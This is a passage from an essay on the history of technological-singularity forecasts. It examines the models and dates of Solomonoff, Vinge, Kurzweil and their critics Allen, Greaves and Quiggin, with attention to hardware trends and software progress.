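dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth depends on c², so this is the hyperbolic case p = 2 from the first section. For any positive R, the community reaches infinity in a finite time, which Solomonoff gives as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1, and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. His assumed budget of $10 million a year corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036.

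The next table follows his equation for that budget.

| Size of community | Years after the start | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 15 days |
| infinite | 11.0 | none |

Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have broken down. He predicted only that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years, which was his milestone G. In the model, it reaches that factor about six weeks before the infinity. By then, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers about every two weeks, and the equations include no delay for this work. Factories would not be able to keep up, so the model would break down well before it reached G.

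The budget has little effect on the predicted date. Cutting it to a hundredth delays the infinity by only about 17 years, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime, until even a small budget buys many machines. The prediction is more sensitive to two other assumptions. One is that milestone E arrives by about 2025. Cheap hardware is no use without a program that can do research on it, and Solomonoff had no trend comparable to falling computer prices from which to predict when that program would arrive.

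The other assumption is that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research. If each halving instead takes a fixed multiple of the effort needed for the last, and spending is constant, growth still reaches infinity in finite time as long as that multiple is below two. At exactly two, growth is only exponential, and above two it is slower still. Solomonoff knew that past improvements had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and called the expectation of further ones a faith based on past performance.

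He added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. His estimate of the cost of brain-equivalent hardware might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which alone would delay the starting date by six to thirteen years. But he might have overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community by at least the same factor. The parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas scientists have to talk to each other, so a machine twice as large should do much more than twice as much science.

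### Research labour on cheaper hardware

Good and Solomonoff described a feedback loop driven by machines that do research, rather than by human births as in von Foerster's and Kremer's models. Their work is therefore the closest precedent for the software singularity, which also depends on feedback through research labour.

Good and Solomonoff both still relied on better or cheaper hardware. Good expected the improved machine to be larger or to acquire new equipment. In Solomonoff's equations, the individual machine never advances past milestone E, and the community grows because a dollar buys more machines each year. Good wrote in 1962 that progress in AI was coming from better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter", but he didn't base his intelligence explosion on better programming.

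A small change turns Solomonoff's model into a software loop. The stock of computers stays fixed, and x stands for the efficiency of the software. If that efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so c rises in proportion to x without any new hardware. The second equation then makes the growth of x proportional to x², so x again follows a hyperbola. This version still assumes constant returns, and later researchers have tried to measure those returns.

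## Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vernor Vinge's first published piece on the singularity, an *Omni* column of January 1983, was partly about a problem for novelists like himself. In the passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he expects people to create intelligences greater than their own "soon", after which the world will pass beyond human understanding. A writer who set a story more than a century ahead therefore needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Vinge gave no date apart from that implied limit of a century.

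Vinge gave dates ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. He distinguishes his idea from the remark that Ulam attributed to von Neumann, because he reads von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. To Vinge, the essential event is the creation of an intelligence greater than ours.

Vinge's mechanism is Good's runaway with an added argument about speed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, and they could create even more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge calls this an "exponential runaway", but he said in *Talk for Accelerating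 Change 2005, September 2005* that a singularity need not involve anything becoming infinite.

### Four routes that depend on chips

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

1. Developers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
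4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for improving human thinking with networks and interfaces. In 1993 he thought this was a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. The internet was developing fastest of the projects he listed, and he thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

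The number of routes gave Vinge confidence, and in 2010 he still considered it one of the strongest arguments for a singularity. But the routes are not independent, since in the NASA paper the first three depend "in large part" on better computer hardware. He dropped that qualification from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version he published in *Whole Earth Review*. In 2003 he added that even the biological route depends on hardware indirectly. Having four routes protects the forecast if research in one field fails, but a long halt in chip progress would delay all of them.

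Vinge's date also came "largely" from the steady improvement of hardware, for which he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec. He also reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Participants disagreed about the computing power of the brain, but most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. That range is close to Vinge's window, though he doesn't show a calculation connecting the two.

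One minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years, in about 2007, and the larger one in 50, in about 2042.

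Vinge thought that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He never estimated how long after computers matched the brain this would be. The hardware trend therefore gives some support for the start of his window in 2005, but much less for its end in 2030.

### Thirty years, or 2030

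Vinge made two claims about timing that people often treat as one. In the abstract of his NASA paper, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body of the paper, he went further and expected superhuman intelligence to be created within those thirty years.

The second claim answered the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out to Vinge privately that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" never comes due if each new forecaster counts from a later date. Vinge avoided that ambiguity by naming calendar years, writing "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

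The thirty years ran out in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The claim in the body of the paper failed, because nobody had built anything that surpassed people in every intellectual and creative respect, as Vinge later described the beings he had in mind. The abstract's claim that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence is also hard to defend. Even if the chips of 2023 were already powerful enough, nobody knew how to program them to do it.

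The second claim remains open until the end of 2030. The *Vernor Vinge* page on Boys Who Cried AI, a site that collects failed predictions, marks his forecast as closed in 2023 and leaves out 2030. That treats his best guess as the whole forecast. Vinge attached no probabilities to either claim, but saying that an event would surprise him did not rule it out. If 2030 passes without a superhuman intelligence, this will count against his reasoning about hardware without strictly refuting it.

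In a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling remarked that 2005 had almost come and the world was still intelligible. But Vinge had given 2005 only as the earliest year in which the singularity would not surprise him, so its absence by then did not contradict his prediction. Sterling argued more convincingly that fast progress in computing does not automatically speed up everything else, since computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks had not.

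People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Vinge conceded in 2008 that there might be no explicit evidence if humanity and its networks jointly became superhuman. A loose standard would make the forecast almost worthless. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so by that standard the singularity had arrived twelve years before 2005. The AI route offers a clearer test, because one can compare a machine with people on the same work.

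### Powerful hardware without a mind

In the 1993 paper, Vinge also considered how the singularity might fail to happen. The brain might be far more powerful than most people at the workshop believed, or the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right to doubt that machines could think. In either case, people would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up", and hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

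Vinge annotated the essay in 2003, and *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints it with the additions. One of them admits that this account had missed what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity. Even with enough raw hardware, people might never learn to organise the parts so that they behave in a superhuman way. Software projects would get larger and larger until engineers could no longer manage them. He summed up this possibility in a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law:

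E = a·log(H)

Here H is the effectiveness of the hardware (its speed, bandwidth and memory), E is the greatest effectiveness any software can achieve on it, and a is a constant. Every doubling of H adds the same amount to E, so if hardware improves exponentially, software improves only linearly.

This law still allows acceleration. If machines did the hardware research and the percentage growth rate of H were proportional to E, hardware would follow dx/dt = x·log(x), Ord's example of faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Vinge's pessimistic scenario also requires that software never become good enough to do the research.

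He described that world in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), his notes for a talk at the Long Now Foundation. In this scenario, people never figure out how to "do the software". Projects meant to exploit faster computers fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and customers stop wanting computers that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers then slow down, and Moore's law ends although physics would have allowed it to continue. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 still asking where the singularity was.

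In this scenario, software holds back hardware. The NASA paper mostly describes the reverse, with better chips making minds possible, though it already includes the idea that chip designers need better automation. Together, the two accounts imply that hardware and software depend on each other, so a forecaster cannot simply assume steady hardware progress.

### Why he kept the date

None of this led Vinge to move his window. In the 2003 annotations he still considered it reasonable, and in the 2007 talk he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. In *Signs of the Singularity*, an article in the June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, he restated the forecast on the condition that the world avoided disasters large enough to stop progress. His expected routes now included a fifth, "Digital Gaia", in which the microprocessors embedded in everyday objects form a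 superhuman network.

Vinge was more cautious about forecasting methods than about his date. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised an audience of computer professionals not to accept any extrapolation of a trend, however sophisticated, and to prepare for several scenarios instead. In 2008 he agreed that using trends for outright forecasts was asking for embarrassment, and claimed only that the hardware trend raised the possibility of a singularity. That claim is much weaker than saying he would be surprised if the singularity arrived after 2030. The only other support he gave for the stronger claim was the variety of possible routes to a singularity.

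In the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a forecast that conflicts with Vinge's. He expected machines to become gradually more intelligent over a long period and strongly suspected that truly intelligent ones would not arrive before 2030. Gordon Moore, whose law was a major basis for Vinge's date, was also sceptical, though he admitted that he did not know why.

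In April 2009, Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quoted an interview in which Vinge said he would personally be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. The headline stated this as a flat prediction. Vinge (2010) said in a talk at a conference on applied AI that the world was on schedule, and he kept his window of 2005 to 2030. Supercomputers could by then do a thousand trillion operations a second, which seemed to him consistent with Moravec's hardware projections. He told the researchers that the next few years of work on self-driving cars and automatic translation would be profoundly interesting, and that any problems they couldn't solve would also be revealing.

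In 2008 Vinge cited Moravec's projection that hardware for roughly human performance would be available by 2010. If the hardware was on track, the lack of a human-level machine in 2010 showed that the remaining delay was mostly in software. Vinge had allowed for such a delay, but he did not then estimate how much longer it would last. In a 2012 interview, he said his position was the same as in 1993 (Socrates, 2012). Metavert's *Vernor Vinge* dates his death to March 2024, about a year after the thirty years from 1993 had ended and more than six years before the end of the window.

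### The signs he told readers to watch for

Vinge expected the science-fiction writers' difficulty to spread to other creative work. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Image and video generators have since come close to that, making elaborate scenes from a short description. In 2005, Vinge estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had superhuman beings somewhere in the background. But he included nearly all of his own stories in that half, and the change in fiction may reflect the popularity of his idea more than the approach of the singularity.

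Vinge also expected automation to take over increasingly skilled work, until only a small elite had productive jobs and technological unemployment became real. The automation he described has happened in some fields. The newsletter Telling the Future notes Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, and OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Both claims come from the companies that built the models, and a model can write most of the code without doing most of the work. Mass unemployment has not followed so far.

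Another symptom was that ideas would spread faster. Vinge felt that radical ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture and now took about eighteen months. He admitted that he might be losing his imagination as he aged, and he left the comparison out of the *Whole Earth Review* version. Nobody can check this prediction without a way to measure the spread of ideas. His related expectation, that the singularity would loom larger until the notion became commonplace, is better supported. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed with him.

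The signs of failure are more useful, because Vinge said what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware performance did not level off in the early 2000s. Single-processor clock speeds stopped rising much around the middle of that decade, but manufacturers got further gains by running many processors in parallel. Large software projects still fail, but demand for advanced chips has not collapsed for lack of programs that can use them, and AI developers want as many as they can get.

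In the 2003 annotations, Vinge listed progress with large software projects and the use of methods borrowed from biology on massively parallel systems among the most important trends to watch. He deserves some credit for the second, which led to today's neural networks, much as Good had expected. But that trend concerns the kind of software that would work and gives no date by which it would produce a superhuman mind. Widespread automation that stopped well short of human ability would also produce most of the same symptoms.

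### How much of the software singularity is in Vinge

Vinge's picture of the event already contains much of the later software idea. He thought the final step might surprise even the researchers, who would protest that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Researchers could take such a step by changing a program, without first building a better computer.

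His "hard takeoff" points the same way. The annotations describe it as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and in September 2005 he suggested it might take less than a hundred. Gizmodo quotes a version from the 2008 article in which one experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. Part of his evidence was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. No factory can design and produce a new generation of chips in a hundred hours, so an explosion that fast would have to run on existing computers. Vinge did not draw this conclusion explicitly, but in the USENIX talk he said only that hardware growth had to continue long enough to create humanity's successors.

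Vinge also saw that faster hardware has limits. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed weakly superhuman, and thought strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind might run for the equivalent of a thousand years without reaching a single human insight, but that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired it first. In present terms, that rewiring would mostly mean changing the software.

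In the USENIX talk, Vinge described how people might write such software. Some projects would be too large and vague for ordinary engineering, although the customers would be sure they could recognise success when they saw it. For these, he thought programming might become more like teaching or evolution, and hardware might at last be powerful enough for old ideas such as neural networks. He warned that these programs would waste enormous amounts of computing power and that the source of the waste would be hard to find. Developers now train large models much as Vinge described, by specifying what counts as a good result and letting an algorithm adjust the program.

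Vinge had a hardware trend going back decades but no comparable measure of software progress. He did not consider whether each improvement in software would make the next one easier or harder to find, or what would happen if the stock of computers stayed fixed while machines gradually took over the research. In his account, human programmers do nearly all the work before the critical step, and he could project only the power of the computers they would have.

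## Kurzweil's dates and the law of accelerating returns

Vinge largely took the steady improvement of hardware for granted. Ray Kurzweil tried to explain it with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he then used to calculate particular years. The law holds that each advance in a technology helps people make the next one, and that innovations multiply each other's effects. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of engineers who designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. Kurzweil expected progress to speed up further once technology "takes full control of its own progression".

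Kurzweil's best-known illustration, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of its first years. The figure can be reproduced from his *Accelerating Intelligence*, in which the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the original rate add up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping each decade, the total is only about 14,800. Nobody can test either number, because progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil derived his dates from computing power, which does have one.

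### Knowledge, computers and money

The mathematics is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. It starts with two equations, in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Together the equations give ordinary exponential growth.

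Kurzweil's data did not have a constant doubling time. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. He therefore added the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that these also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = a·e^(bt)·W

The solution is an exponential of an exponential. Kurzweil knew that other equations, such as dW/dt = W², reach infinity in finite time, and he rejected them. A hyperbola like von Foerster's gives a date for the singularity, which is when the curve becomes infinite. Because Kurzweil's curve has no such date, he had to choose a level of computing power that would count as a singularity.

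In this model, all the extra acceleration comes from growing budgets. If spending levelled off, W would return to ordinary exponential growth, so the model cannot produce an explosion on a fixed stock of computers. Kurzweil also gives a version that accelerates without budgets, in which ideas reinforce each other as users of a network do, and growth follows dW/dt = W + W·log(W). His only support for the W·log(W) term is the analogy with the internet and the shape of the data he wanted to explain.

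Kurzweil's choice of data is also open to dispute. He plotted memory per dollar, processor speed, internet hosts, the size of a genetic database and citations in nanotechnology. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he seems to have picked his examples selectively, since he does not mention the many technologies that have not followed the law. One of his series, processor clock speed, levelled off at about the time the book appeared, though he had foreseen the move to parallel processors.

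### The arithmetic behind 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated the computing power of a brain by scaling up programs that imitate small parts of it. Moravec's figure for image processing in the retina gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needs about 10¹¹, and the regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives 10¹⁴. Scaling up a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum gives 10¹⁵. To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶. Simulating the details of every neuron would take about 10¹⁹, but he thought this might be necessary only for copying a particular person's mind.

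He then fitted a curve to the price of computing in the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000, eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2045. The appendix lists three years in which it crosses a threshold:

| Threshold | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Year |
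|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 10²¹ | 2037 |
| Ten billion human brains for $1,000 | 10²⁶ | 2049 |

In the main text, Kurzweil brought the first date forward to about 2020 by counting special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet. He added that the software "will take about a decade longer", which is roughly how he arrived at 2029 for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his expectation that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's conversation from a person's. Kurzweil also bet that this would happen by 2029.

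The calculation for 2045 has four steps:

1. By 2030 the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or perhaps 10²⁰ with special chips and idle computers. Each year's new hardware therefore adds 10²⁶ to 10²⁹.
3. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶, so one year's hardware at least equals all of humanity.
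4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. A year's hardware then adds 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence a billionfold by then, which he considered a profound expansion of intelligence. He thought the early 2030s would not yet bring one. AI Impacts points out that his calculation does not explain this choice. If machines equalled all of humanity in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why that would not already be profoundly disruptive.

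The date depends heavily on the choice of threshold. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, with $1 trillion of spending a year, new hardware would equal humanity's total in about 2026 and exceed it a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold only in 2049. The date is much less sensitive to the estimate for the brain. Kurzweil calculated that the singularity would come only about eight years later if his figure were a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it were a billion times too low.

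This robustness depends on the curve continuing to steepen, and so far it has not. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 bought computing power of about 10¹⁴ in 2023, a hundredth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, even by his own later data. His projected curve had passed 10¹⁴ around the end of 2016, so hardware was about six years behind. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double every six or seven months from 2023. If it doubled every two years, it would reach that level shortly after 2100. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects at most 10¹⁹ by 2045.

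This counts heavily against the calculation for 2045 but much less against the 2029 date, because the first human-level AI does not have to run on a $1,000 computer. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. If his estimate for the brain is right, somebody could have run a human-level program that year, but nobody had one.

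### What he has kept and changed

Kurzweil has kept both dates. According to the publisher's description of his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent in the 2030s, and people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his claims that AI will match any person at any task by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence by merging with AI.

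The first of these claims is much stricter than the Turing test. A program could hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a roof. So in 2029, three years from now, people may disagree about whether Kurzweil's forecast came true even if they agree about what the machines can do.

The predicted size of the expansion in 2045 has also varied. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote of a factor of trillions in one passage and a billion in the passage that sets the date. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a billion, while the publisher of the sequel promises a "millionfold" gain. Some of these figures concern the world's hardware and others the minds of people who merge with it. But each factor of a thousand corresponds to seven or eight years on his curve, and the predicted date has remained 2045.

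In July 2026, the heads of OpenAI and other companies were saying that the singularity had begun. The AI critic Gary Marcus disagreed in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, using Kurzweil's definition among others. Citing an interview with TIME, Marcus reports that Kurzweil defines the singularity as the moment when humans merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and become "much smarter". No one has done that, so the singularity has not happened by Kurzweil's definition, however capable AI systems have become.

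### Software from the brain

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence and expected the software to come from studying the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, eventually with tiny robots in its blood vessels. They would work out what each region does, write a program that does the same, and then improve the program. His main example was Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, which could already locate and identify sounds.

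Kurzweil argued that the complexity of the brain's design was manageable. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, and only about half of that concerns the brain. The initial design of a brain would then take up less space than Microsoft Word. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

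To show that this work would finish in time, Kurzweil pointed to more exponential trends, saying that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. AI Impacts notes that he never measured the growth of understanding in years or compared it with the growth of hardware. Twice as much scanner data does not give researchers twice as much insight, so the decade he allowed for software was little more than a guess.

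AI developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data without waiting for the brain scans. The brain inspired the general idea of these networks, but developers did not have to find out how any of its regions understands a sentence.

Kurzweil deserves partial credit, because his own work on speech recognition was closer to this method than his forecast was. One of his companies had taught a computer to recognise speech well by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. He saw that other computers could then copy the result in seconds, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. He also expected intelligent machines to rely on such self-organising methods, but he was wrong about where the methods would come from. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have predicted the year correctly despite being wrong about much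 of the mechanism.

### Grading the predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009 and 2019 in dozens of specific statements. He later graded his forecasts for 2009 and found 102 of 108 correct by one count and 127 of 147 by another. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sought a more independent assessment in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people took part, and one of them rated all 172. Another group rated statements separately through Youtopia, a site that awarded points for volunteering.

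Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. According to the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the assessors received them in random order. Thirty-four volunteers returned ratings, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Who graded | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
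|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers could not decide about the rest. Kurzweil added that even the predictions counted as wrong were not all wrong.

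Part of the gap comes from how the graders divided the text. If four statements depend on one technology that fails to appear, Armstrong's method counts four failures, but Kurzweil might count one. Dividing the text can also raise his score. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but marked as true the much easier prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

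Loose wording also explains some of the disagreement. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear", glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and people would have fast wireless internet everywhere. A generous grader could mark this correct because of the wireless internet, while a strict one could mark it wrong because of the glasses. Kurzweil also seems to have called a technology common once shops sold it, while the volunteers wanted to see people using it. Some volunteers may not have known about recent products. Nobody appears to have tested how much each reason contributes.

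Armstrong's figures are more believable than Kurzweil's because Armstrong's assessors had no stake in the result, though they were a small, self-selected group. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, but nobody knows what chance would be. The predictions also depend on each other, so a single mistake about virtual reality produced many of the failures for 2019. All the assessors who rated them rejected the claims that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the 1999 book as one of five case studies.

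In 2020, a reader who reviewed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 found that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, for example by expecting carbon nanotube chips, but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and usable machine translation had arrived, some of them only in the few years before the deadline. The reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the speech and translation programs of the time. This is only one person's impression, but it is awkward for the law of accelerating returns, because the evidence for that law was mostly about hardware.

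### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but argued that running existing programs faster would not be enough. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI needs new software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

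They called their main reason the complexity brake. The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance reveals how much remains to be understood. Progress therefore slows where Kurzweil expected it to speed up. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as saying that his timetable would require "a massive acceleration" in scientific understanding of every facet of the brain.

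Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month, again relying on the genome. He argued that it contains too little information to specify a different design for every circuit, so most of the variation must come from a few repeating patterns. This fairly answers the claim that the brain has no simple plan. However, a short description can still be very hard to discover, and Kurzweil himself thought that a brain becomes about a billion times more complex as it interacts with the world.

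Cannon (2011) gave a better answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that engineers can model and simulate systems they do not understand, so building a superhuman machine does not require a theory of the mind. He was thinking of brain scans, which also turned out to be unnecessary, but his general point has held up. Without a detailed science of human thought, developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems, and they do not fully understand how the resulting networks work.

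By late 2026, Allen and Greaves had turned out to be wrong about what the software required. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who describes models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and by 2026 had reportedly solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Allen and Greaves did not expect anything like this before neuroscience had made huge progress. Their forecast is still open, because it concerns human-level AI by 2045 and today's systems cannot yet do everything a person can.

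The brake did not stop people from building AI, but it may still apply to AI research. The same post of November 2026 summarises arguments by the technologist Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each further gain in AI takes more research, money and compute than the last. Against this, it cites the evaluation group METR, which guesses that AI itself caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Allen and Greaves had no data on this because people did all the research in 2011, but their idea that progress makes further progress harder is still the main objection to a software singularity.

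### Quiggin and the demand for computation

The Australian economist John Quiggin raised a different objection, which would matter even if Kurzweil were right about chips. In *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin (2005) observed that technology outside computing was advancing very slowly. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him by sea, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. He took only the appeal to Moore's law seriously, and asked how a thousandfold fall in the price of computing over twenty years would affect the economy.

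The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, total spending on computing is proportional to price^(1−ε). When the price halves, spending rises by 41% if ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% if ε is 0.5. In the first case, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, so a growing share of production improves as fast as computers do. In the second, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. Growth stays at its usual rate of about 3% only if ε stays very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

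Quiggin estimated that ε was a little above 1. He suggested that it might stay there because some problems, such as weather forecasting, require exponential increases in computation for steady improvement, so even exponentially cheaper computers bring only steady gains. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out unprecedented growth and thought that even a small chance of it deserved planning.

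In the comments on his earlier post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), readers argued about software. One complained that there was no Moore's law for software quality. Another, who sold image-processing programs to printers, said that the programs' speed had doubled only about once a decade, and that most of the biggest increases had come from better software. Both argued only from personal experience, but the second had noticed that better software was a source of progress, which Kurzweil's price curve does not measure.

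Quiggin reposted the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle describing superhuman AI as 20 years away, like fusion power. He wrote that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the claims now being made. The comparison with fusion does not fit Kurzweil very well, because fusion is jokingly said to stay always the same distance away, while Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away when the book came out and is now three years away. Quiggin gives no calculation for his own figure of 20 years.

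Quiggin was more cautious when he reposted the review on 29 November. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) says that most of the review applies to the current AI boom, but accepts that coding and mathematics may be radically transformed while other fields hardly change. If "super-intelligent agents" become real, he expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy. He finds the limited outcome a bit more plausible at present because spending on AI output seems to have flattened as its price falls, but says no one can be sure.

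The elasticity argument has therefore held up better than the title of the October post. It depends on something measurable, though the measurements so far do not settle it. But the argument is about customers, and an AI company could use its own models to improve its own software even if the rest of the economy bought no more computing than before. Coding and mathematics, the two fields Quiggin concedes, are among those such research needs most.

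## Programs that improve themselves: Eurisko, seed AI and AlphaEvolve

Solomonoff's artificial researchers and Kurzweil's engineers sped up progress by making computers cheaper or faster. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build a program that would get better by rewriting its own rules while running on the same computer. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper named after the program, dates the project to 1976 and reports results in eight fields, from set theory to the design of imaginary warships.

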